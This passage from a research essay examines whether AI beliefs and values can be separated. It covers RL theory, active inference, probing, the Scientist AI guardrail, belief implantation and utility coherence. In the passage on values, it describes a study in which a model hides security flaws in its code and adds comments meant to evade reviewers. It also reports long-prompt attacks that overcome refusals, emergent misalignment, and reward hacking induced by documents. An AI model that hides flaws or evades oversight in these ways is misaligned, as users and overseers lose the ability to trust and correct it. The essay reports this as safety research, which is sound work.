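$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. If we substitute that into $J$, the reference probabilities cancel:

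$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times the exponential of the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as an update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward serves as evidence. This has the same form as Savage's problem, since the final model contains only the product of the prior and a reward term, and different pairs of factors can give the same product.

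Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the developer gives the second answer a reward higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which multiplies its weight by 4:

$$0.8 \times 1 \;:\; 0.2 \times 4 \;=\; 0.8 : 0.8$$

The trained model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. A different reference model that started at 0.5 for each answer, and received no reward for either, would give the same probabilities. But if the developer later decides that the reward was a mistake and removes its effect, the trained model should return to its original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the other model should stay at 0.5.

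With a copy of the reference model, the developer can tell them apart. The reward difference between the two answers is

$$\beta \left[\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right] = \beta \ln 4$$

for the first model and zero for the second. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, uses this relation to train models on human preferences without building a separate reward model. The calculation recovers rewards only up to a constant for each question, and the developer has to know $\beta$. It also assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training only approximates. Without the reference model, the final probabilities say nothing about how much came from the reward.

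A developer who keeps the reference model can also transfer the effect of the reward to another model. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), Mitchell and colleagues did this between models of different sizes. Suppose reward training changed a small model's probabilities for two answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7, multiplying the odds of the second answer by 3.5. If a larger reference model gives the same answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, applying that factor changes them to 0.72 and 0.28. They found that using a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while taking the fine-tuning from a larger model mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that the two stages of training contribute somewhat different things, but it doesn't show that one supplies the beliefs and the other the values.

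The formula does not separate a model's beliefs from its values. The probability that a language model gives to a text is not its degree of belief in what the text says. It may give a high probability to "lightning never strikes twice" because people often write it, or to a sentence about a talking wolf because the prompt began a fairy tale. A true answer can get a low probability because there are many ways to word it. The reward isn't necessarily what the trained model values. If the developer rewards correct answers about kidney disease, the model may learn new facts, learn to report facts it already had, or learn which answers the graders like. All three changes could appear in the formula as the same factor.

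### Preferences written as predictions

The developers of the systems described so far at least intend reward and prediction to be different things. *Active inference* describes both as probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain, and some engineers now use it to design agents. In this theory, an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When what it senses doesn't match the prediction, the agent can change its beliefs to fit what it senses, or act so that it senses what it predicted. Both responses reduce the mismatch, so the theory covers Anscombe's detective and her shopper with a single rule.

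In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) give prior beliefs about outcomes the role that utility functions have in economics. They suggest that someone who didn't believe she would eat dinner would have no reason to shop for ingredients. In one version of their theory, these priors affect only which plans the agent considers likely. In another, they are part of the agent's model of the world and bias its expectations about the future towards what it prefers. They compare this bias to human optimism and accept that the expectations may be false.

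If that were the whole account, a developer could hardly make the agent's forecasts more accurate without weakening its goals. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, reply that the theory's notation has run two things together. Writers use the same symbol, $P(o)$, for the observations the agent prefers and for those its model predicts. But the predictions change as the agent gathers evidence, while the preferences usually stay fixed. Champion and colleagues therefore use a *forecast* distribution $F$ for what the agent expects and a *target* distribution $T$ for what it wants. One part of the score for a plan is then

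$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\ln T(o)\big]$$

and the rest rewards the agent for gaining information. Suppose $T$ gives 0.9 to having dinner and 0.1 to going hungry, and the agent forecasts a 95% chance of dinner if it shops and 5% if it stays at home. Shopping scores about −0.2 and staying at home about −2.2. The 0.9 is not a forecast, because the agent can fully expect to go hungry if it stays in. The logarithm of $T$ is working as a utility, and someone could replace it without changing $F$.

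de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, also treat planning as a kind of probabilistic inference, but they write the predictive model, the preferences and the drive to seek information as separate factors. So the theory does show that one procedure can handle beliefs and values together. It doesn't show that they are the same thing, any more than keeping two accounts in the same currency merges them.

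Beliefs and preferences are still linked. To derive the usual formulas, theorists assume that the target and the predictive model agree about what the agent will observe in each state. Suppose a thermometer reads "warm" 90% of the time in a warm room and 20% of the time in a cold one. Whatever state of the room the agent prefers, it can then only aim to see "warm" between 20% and 90% of the time. If someone corrects its beliefs about the thermometer and the 90% becomes 70%, some of its former preferences are no longer possible. Champion and colleagues add in a later version that the restriction disappears if observations reveal the state exactly. Defining the agent's preferences over the room's real temperature would also avoid the restriction, but then some of the theory's formulas no longer follow.

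### Changing a network's internal states

Researchers have also looked for beliefs and goals inside ordinary networks, by altering the internal activity and watching how the behaviour changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They gave it no board and no rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. For the model trained on randomly generated games, the probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

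A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the information also changed the moves the model predicted. They adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. Compared with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, the unedited model made 2.68 errors on average and the edited model made 0.12. The edit worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the model can't have memorised. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, found a simpler encoding, in which the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding a single direction to the model's activity is enough to flip a disc in this representation.

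Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found similar board information in seven kinds of language model, as reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. But when Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained an Othello model to reconstruct whole boards for *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), its mistaken boards often allowed the same next moves as the correct ones. This resembles value equivalence, since the model represents the differences that matter for its task and can blur the rest.

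The Othello state meets several tests for a belief. It represents how things are, changes with each new move, and affects many predictions at once. But the model trained on random games has no goal of winning, so the experiment can't show whether someone could edit the board state without changing a goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that was rewarded during training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. They found eleven channels, each a kind of internal map of the maze, that responded to the position of the cheese. By raising the activity at another point on one of these maps, they could often send the network to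 that point instead. Their control was only partial, because the network was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the top right.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the edit may have given the network a false belief about where the cheese is and left its goals unchanged. A person who wanted the cheese but had been misinformed about its location would also walk to the wrong place. In a network that uses the position of the cheese only to walk towards it, "the cheese is there" and "go there" may be the same state. We could separate them in a network that sometimes seeks cheese and sometimes avoids it. If editing the same channels changed both the place it approaches and the place it avoids, those channels would be serving two different goals, as a belief can.

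### An AI with predictions and no goals

Some researchers would rather build the separation into a system than look for it after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict the world without trying to achieve anything in it. One part, a world model, would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. When the data include something a person wrote, the system would treat the fact that the person wrote it as the observation to be explained. This is meant to keep the system from confusing what people are likely to write with what is true.

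One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm and block it if the chance is too high. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 70%, says that the chance of harm is 1%, and a rival theory, with a probability of 30%, says 40%. Averaging over both gives

$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.127$$

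so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would stop the action. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it. The developer could change the limit without changing the probabilities, or correct a theory without changing the limit.

Bengio and colleagues think such a system would stay free of goals mainly because its training has a single correct answer. Given the data and the initial probabilities of the theories, Bayes' rule fixes the probability for every question, so the system has no room to prefer answers that serve some purpose. But this describes perfect training. A real network only approximates the right probabilities, and its errors could favour some outcomes over others. The MuZero results from He and colleagues show how uneven such errors can be, although MuZero is trained very differently.

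Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. If training rewards a system for accuracy after people have seen its answers, it could learn to choose forecasts that come true because people believe them. Bengio and colleagues want the system to answer as if its predictions had no effect on the world. That removes the incentive, but the answer may be less useful to the bank's customers, who need to know what will happen now that everyone has read the forecast.

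Someone could also easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and having another program carry out the answers. The Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would, and its designers can't prevent this just by keeping its predictions accurate. The goal would at least be written in the question, where a developer could read and change it.

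The most serious objection is probably that systems which act will outcompete systems which only inform. Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), because people will pay for systems to act and because such systems can choose what to learn from. Grimm and colleagues' argument about limited capacity supports the objection. A predictor that has to be right about everything will need more resources than one that has to be right only about what affects its reward. Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers this, since companies could keep their agents and add the predictor as a check. But someone would still have to define harm and set the limit, and the agents behind the guardrail would still have beliefs and goals mixed together in their weights.

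## Changing what a language model believes and checking its values

Researchers try to change a language model's belief by stating the new claim in the prompt, editing the weights where the model seems to store the old one, or training the model on documents that treat the new claim as true. They need such methods because a developer can't look up a false belief in a file and correct it. Researchers usually test a method by implanting a falsehood, so that if the model goes back to the truth, they know the method has failed. Real corrections may be easier, since the truth agrees with more of what the model has already learned.

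In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving models false beliefs about dangerous topics, so that criminals who get past the safeguards learn nothing useful. Developers could also mislead a misaligned model about how closely people monitor it. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts.

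### Three ways to change a belief

The simplest method is to write the fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This doesn't change the weights, so the new belief lasts only as long as the prompt stays in place.

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes a single fact by editing one matrix of weights. They treated the matrix $W$ as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", the matrix receives a list of numbers $k_*$, the key, and returns $Wk_*$, which carries information about the subject. ROME finds an output $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces it:

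$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys of other text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ turns the fraction into $v_* - Wk_*$, so the output is $v_*$, as intended. Using $C$ puts most of the change where it will disturb other facts least.

Suppose a matrix has only two weights, 3 and 1, and the subject's key is (1, 1), so the output is 4, and the editor wants it to be 6. Other facts use the first weight much more than the second, so we give $C$ the values 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The formula then changes the weights to 3.2 and 2.8. The subject's output is now 6, while the output for another fact with the key (1, 0) rises only from 3 to 3.2. If the editor had added 1 to each weight instead, the other fact's output would have risen to 4.

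The same group's next method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers so that it can edit many facts at once. A more recent method, AlphaEdit, restricts the changes to directions not used by the knowledge it is meant to preserve.

These methods assume that a fact has a location in the model. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) examines how models retrieve facts they learned in fine-tuning. It finds that one route involves both attention mechanisms that depend on the task, which move information between words, and components in the final layers that extract information about the particular person or thing. An edit to one matrix may therefore change the model's answer to one kind of question about a fact but not to others. Editing can also damage a model more generally, as Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues reported in *Model editing harms general abilities of large language models* (2024).

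*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true, so no one has to find where the model stores the fact. Wang and colleagues first write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In one of their examples, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and use frozen butter. A language model extracts the key facts from this description and lists the kinds of document that might mention them, such as textbooks and news articles. It then plans, writes and revises many documents of each kind. The researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were text from its original training.

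The description helps specify what else would be different. A one-sentence edit stating only that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, doesn't specify whether the length of the year changes or some other mechanism keeps it the same, so the model could give either answer.

### How deep the new beliefs go

A model might repeat an implanted claim without relying on it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models use a new belief in related tasks, keep it when challenged, and represent it internally in the same way as their existing knowledge.

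Researchers implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some concerned supposed events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were false accounts of earlier events, or plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge, such as a cubic law of gravity.

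Slocum and colleagues tried to give each method a fair chance. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence claims. For synthetic documents, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and markers, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

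To test how far a false belief about baking spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced answers that fitted the false fact, except for the most extreme claims. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief.

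The difference between prompting and training on synthetic documents appeared when the model's false belief was challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the belief for four rounds. Prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent to accept it.

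Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts into Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). They found almost no relationship between the length of its reasoning and its belief in the falsehoods. In one answer, the model stated that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still gave 450°F as the temperature. The model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning.

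Some implanted beliefs appeared only in answers to certain kinds of question. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the true version when they showed it both and asked which was more likely. It is hard to say what such a model believes about gravity. The implanted law plays only part of the role of a belief, because it guides the model's calculations but not its judgements about the law itself.

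For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using the model's activity on 200 general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, after implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones in it. They trained a probe to find a single internal pattern that separated all the false facts from the true ones, including 20 facts they had not implanted. Each time, they left a subject out of the training and tested the probe on it. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

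The probe may have detected signs of the training method instead of disbelief. Synthetic documents use more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on a pattern that responds to how normal a text seems. It also used a pattern connected with hypothetical scenarios, so the model could be representing some implanted facts as hypothetical. That would explain how it can calculate with a cubic law and still label it false.

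### Beliefs from a prompt and from another checkpoint

Document training needs a new round of fine-tuning for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. During training, the model saw a fact in the tags and then a document written as if the fact were true. They also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tags as a sign of falsehood.

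They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On facts from two public datasets, the rate also rose with more training but stayed lower.

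On some questions about consequences and rough estimates, this model came close to models trained on documents about the single fact. It backed down more easily than those models did when a user insisted that it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without naming the source. That raised the score further, but they warn that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more strongly.

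They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in its internal activity. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, translates a model's intermediate states into the words those states make more likely. When the original model processed a false claim, the translation often included words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the newly trained model, these words appeared no more often for false claims in the tags than for true ones.

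Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by asking models whether various things were real, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones, so a perfect score is 1. The model trained on thousands of facts in tags kept most of this ability. Scores on three capability tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the implanted fact and standard benchmarks could miss the loss.

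The test of what is real comes from Peter Nutter and colleagues' work on *grafting*, or moving a belief from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to another. Developers usually do this by training a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, on one checkpoint and then attaching it to a different one. This could let them create a correction once and apply it to later versions.

*Graft organisms*, a released collection of such adapters, suggests that an adapter's effect on a finished chat model depends heavily on the checkpoint it was trained on. Adapters trained on an early checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model had essentially no effect when attached to the chat model, probably because the two models' internal representations were too different. Adapters trained on a later checkpoint, after the model had begun to learn from example conversations, worked as well as ones trained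 directly on the chat model.

The collection covers values and quirks. Its creators trained one of these, labelled "animal welfare", with synthetic documents, so the method is not specific to beliefs. Whether documents change a belief or a value depends on what they contain, so a developer who wants to change only a belief has to check that the documents don't also teach a value.

### What happens to values

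Very few studies have implanted a neutral or true fact in a model and compared its preferences before and after. Slocum and colleagues chose to study isolated factual beliefs and leave normative ones to later work. They implanted both true and false facts, but they used the true ones as a control for their probes, not to test for changes in the model's values.

A safety check by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a before-and-after test. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false instructions for four dangerous activities, such as a recipe for a Molotov cocktail made from orange juice and baking soda. The model still refused direct requests. When a very long prompt overcame its refusals, the model almost always gave the harmless false instructions. Its general abilities stayed roughly the same, and its score on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90.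 Wang and colleagues describe the retrained models as slightly more harmful.

An automated attack that searches for text to defeat a model's refusals also failed on the original model but worked on the retrained ones. The new beliefs could explain some of this, since giving out a firebomb recipe does less harm if the model really believes that a firebomb contains orange juice. But the model still called its recipe extremely dangerous, and HarmBench covers many other kinds of harm. By the rule for separating justified changes from side effects, the lower score looks more like a side effect, though a small one. Training on any 40,000 documents might also have lowered the score, and checking this would require a model trained on harmless ones.

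Another experiment by Wang and colleagues kept the goal fixed and changed a belief about how to achieve it. They told a model in its system prompt to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. They also used synthetic documents to teach it that human reviewers never read code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model kept hiding flaws and sometimes added such a comment, which would make the flaws easier to find.

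This is how a change of belief should combine with an unchanged goal. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the experiment can't show whether training would have changed a goal of the model's own. When asked to consider the claim about reviewers, the model recognised it as false. Putting the claim in the prompt also had a similar effect to training.

A proper test would state the relevant facts in the question, as in the test for the agent that sends parcels. Suppose we train a model that cares about the climate to believe that Roman concrete absorbs methane. Before and after training, we could ask it to choose between two other building materials, telling it how much each costs and how much methane each absorbs. If only the belief has changed, the model should be willing to pay as much as before to remove a tonne of methane.

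Such a test also needs control models. For each of three false facts, *What happens when you train models on false facts* measures beliefs that would be more likely if the fact were true. For comparison, it also trains models on three other datasets that vary in truthfulness. If a dataset of unrelated falsehoods changed the same answers, the cause would be training on false text rather than the particular fact. An experiment on values could use the same design.

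The measurements would need to be more reliable than a single question. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) asked models in separate prompts to explain why they held each of two opposing sides of a public debate. For example, they asked a model why it believed that sweatshops harm workers, and also why it believed that sweatshops are a necessary part of development. A score of 100 means that the two answers agree completely, and 0 means that they contradict each other completely.

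Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, scored 32. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 69, but it refused to answer at least one side in about 45% of the pairs, and two refusals count as full agreement. Some models may just have been writing the argument that the prompt asked for. Either way, a slight change of wording could cause an apparent change of values after training, so a researcher would have to ask each question in several ways and know how much the answers vary without training.

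### When bad advice changes more than a belief

Training on wrong answers can have much larger effects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Some of these models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly harmful in the same way.

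In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a similar effect after training models on incorrect answers in several subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate patterns. One pattern that became stronger during this training is normally active on text by or about morally bad characters. Strengthening it in the original model made its answers more harmful, and weakening it in the retrained model made its answers less harmful.

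Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text. When it later trains on bad advice, it could learn each piece of advice separately, or it could shift towards imitating a kind of speaker who would give such advice and who also has views on many other subjects.

A calculation shows why the shift can happen. Suppose a model treats each training answer as evidence about who is speaking. At first, it assigns a 98% probability that the speaker is well informed and honest, 1.5% that the speaker is honest but mistaken about the subject, and 0.5% that the speaker knows the truth and wants to do harm.

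| Speaker | Chance of giving a bad answer | Before | After one bad answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | 0.01 | 98% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistaken and honest | 0.5 | 1.5% | 37.9% | 73.6% |
| Informed and harmful | 0.5 | 0.5% | 12.6% | 24.5% |

The probability that the speaker is harmful has risen from 0.5% to nearly 25%. More bad answers of this kind can't raise it above 25%, because a mistaken speaker would give them just as often. A harmful speaker is more likely to give answers that look deliberate, as hidden flaws in otherwise competent code might, so enough of those would bring the probability close to 100%. If the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, an honest expert would provide it too, so the code is only weak evidence about the speaker. This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' control experiment, which used requests of this kind.

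This is again the problem of inferring beliefs and values from choices, because training that rewards wrong answers doesn't specify whether the model should learn a false belief or a bad aim.

Emergent misalignment may occur because researchers changed a model's beliefs and this also changed its values. Alternatively, the data may have trained the model to act like a certain kind of speaker from the start, so the training was never a pure belief edit. If the first explanation were right, implanting false claims in other ways should also produce broad harm. Wang and colleagues' models came to accept false instructions on four dangerous subjects, but their safety scores fell only slightly. In the training documents, many apparently independent authors treated the claims as ordinary facts, which is evidence more about the world than about any one speaker's character.

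The second reading therefore seems better supported. But no experiment described here has taught the same false medical claims to one model through neutral documents and to another through bad advice, then given both the same test of values. Without that comparison, differences in the models, the subjects and the amount of training could explain part of the contrast.

*sdf_can_detangle_em* comes close to this comparison. It first trained models on documents meant to give them certain beliefs, then on risky financial advice, and compared them with models trained only on the advice. The paper cautions that its documents differed in more than the intended beliefs. Some sets presented the characters differently when assigning blame, and the sets also varied in whether the harm happened or someone prevented it. Documents without moral content were difficult to write, even when the aim was to change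 only a belief.

An exploratory study, *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, looked for what had changed inside a model trained on bad medical advice. Of 1,008 attention components, it identified 17 whose activity mattered most. Copying their activity from the original model into the retrained one repaired it, and removing a single direction from the retrained model's activity partly repaired it. This suggests that the training changed something fairly compact, which is easier to explain if the model learned a general tendency than if it learned hundreds of separate medical errors. But the medical results rest on only 30 to 36 questions, and the author is more confident about whether each effect was positive or negative than about its exact size.

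A belief is much harder to distinguish from a kind of speaker when the belief is about the model itself. For the preliminary Anthropic study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Claude exploits flaws in the way its training scores it. The documents discussed this behaviour without giving examples of it. The models became more or less likely to behave that way depending on what the documents claimed.

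A person can read that people like her tend to cheat without starting to cheat, but a language model may treat a description of Claude as both a fact and an instruction for how to continue text in which Claude is speaking. The claim "Claude exploits its scoring" could then change the model's behaviour directly, without giving it any reason to prefer cheating. Claims about AI systems are therefore probably harder to implant safely than claims about subjects such as baking.

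Political training shows a weaker form of this spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect as questions moved further from the original topics, but still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. Political conversations combine factual beliefs, values and a speaker's identity, so the result doesn't show which of them carried over.

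### Changes during long conversations

A model's stated views can also shift without any change to its weights. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read for a while, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool or action implied a view. For example, a model might say it supports veganism but choose a restaurant that doesn't serve vegan food.

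In the debates, pairs of models argued for ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. In the reading test, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of their positions that changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
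|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The figures for debate probably overstate how often models change their views in ordinary use. For each safety question, one model in a pair had answered and the other had refused, so many of the questions were close calls. When models did their own web research, their stated views changed much less, by 1.7% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

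Geng and colleagues call all these views beliefs, but most of them combine beliefs with values. Opposition to gun control, for example, may rest on a prediction about crime or on the importance of personal freedom. The researchers also had one model try to persuade another in five different ways, which could help separate the two. GPT-5 changed its stated view 72.7% of the time when the other model relied on information, 65.7% when it appealed to empathy and 60.8% when it appealed to values. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view slightly more often in response to empathy (29.3%) than to information (27.2%).

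If the models had changed only their factual beliefs, we would expect information to have a much larger advantage over the other approaches. Those approaches may have changed the models' values, or the models may have tended to agree with whoever they were talking to. An appeal to empathy can also contain facts, such as how a policy affects a particular family. Stating the disputed facts in the final question would help distinguish these explanations.

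The models' stated views and actions also changed at different rates. In one-sided persuasion, stated views shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions considerably more often than its stated views. A developer who checked a deployed model only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss much of the change. Starting a new conversation should undo the change, unless the assistant's memory of the old conversation carries over.

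## Changing what a language model values and checking its beliefs

A developer who wants to correct a model's values first needs to know whether the model has stable ones. The models Geng and colleagues studied changed many of their positions during a conversation, and such drift can look like a successful correction. Two research groups tested whether models' preferences are consistent with one another and reached nearly opposite conclusions, although they used many of the same statements.

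### Whether there is a stable value to correct

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they would prefer to be true. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks A counts as indifferent.

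They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model's chance of choosing $x$ is then the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Circular preferences also became rarer as model size increased, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

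Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities obey expected utility theory. For example, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of the two prizes. Larger models followed the theory more closely. These lotteries resemble the ones Karni and Schmeidler proposed, so they help to measure a model's values if the model accepts the stated odds.

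Other questions didn't state the probabilities. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Larger models again fitted this formula, which is Jeffrey's formula for desirability, better. But under Bolker's theorem, many pairs of probability and desirability functions can satisfy the formula for the same preferences. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model's preferences are consistent, but it doesn't separate what the model expects from what it values.

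The fitted utilities also include instrumental value. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more it valued a starting point according to where it was likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. So a strong preference for some outcome may rest on a prediction about its effects. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio seems worth correcting, but the descriptions were brief, and we can't tell how much of it comes from assumptions the model made about the people involved.

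Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that fitting a utility function shows much. They tested whether a model still prefers an option after that option is improved. For example, a model that prefers a law protecting some religious minorities to a new national park should also prefer a law protecting all of them to the park.

They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably agreed with the order of the steps. Then they had the tested model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. A ladder passes against a fixed statement if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

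On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. When Ajayi and colleagues compared two steps of a ladder directly, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model may agree that the fifth step is better than the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often than the fifth over the same third option. Larger models were not consistently more coherent, but reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

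| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single changed answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail this test, but a model that rejects all seven steps every time passes, even though the improvements don't affect its choices. This leniency may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which passed most often, at 80.1% with reasoning. Its choices changed little from step to step on average, and they showed a reliable trend in only 58% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed far less often but showed a reliable trend in 86.1%.

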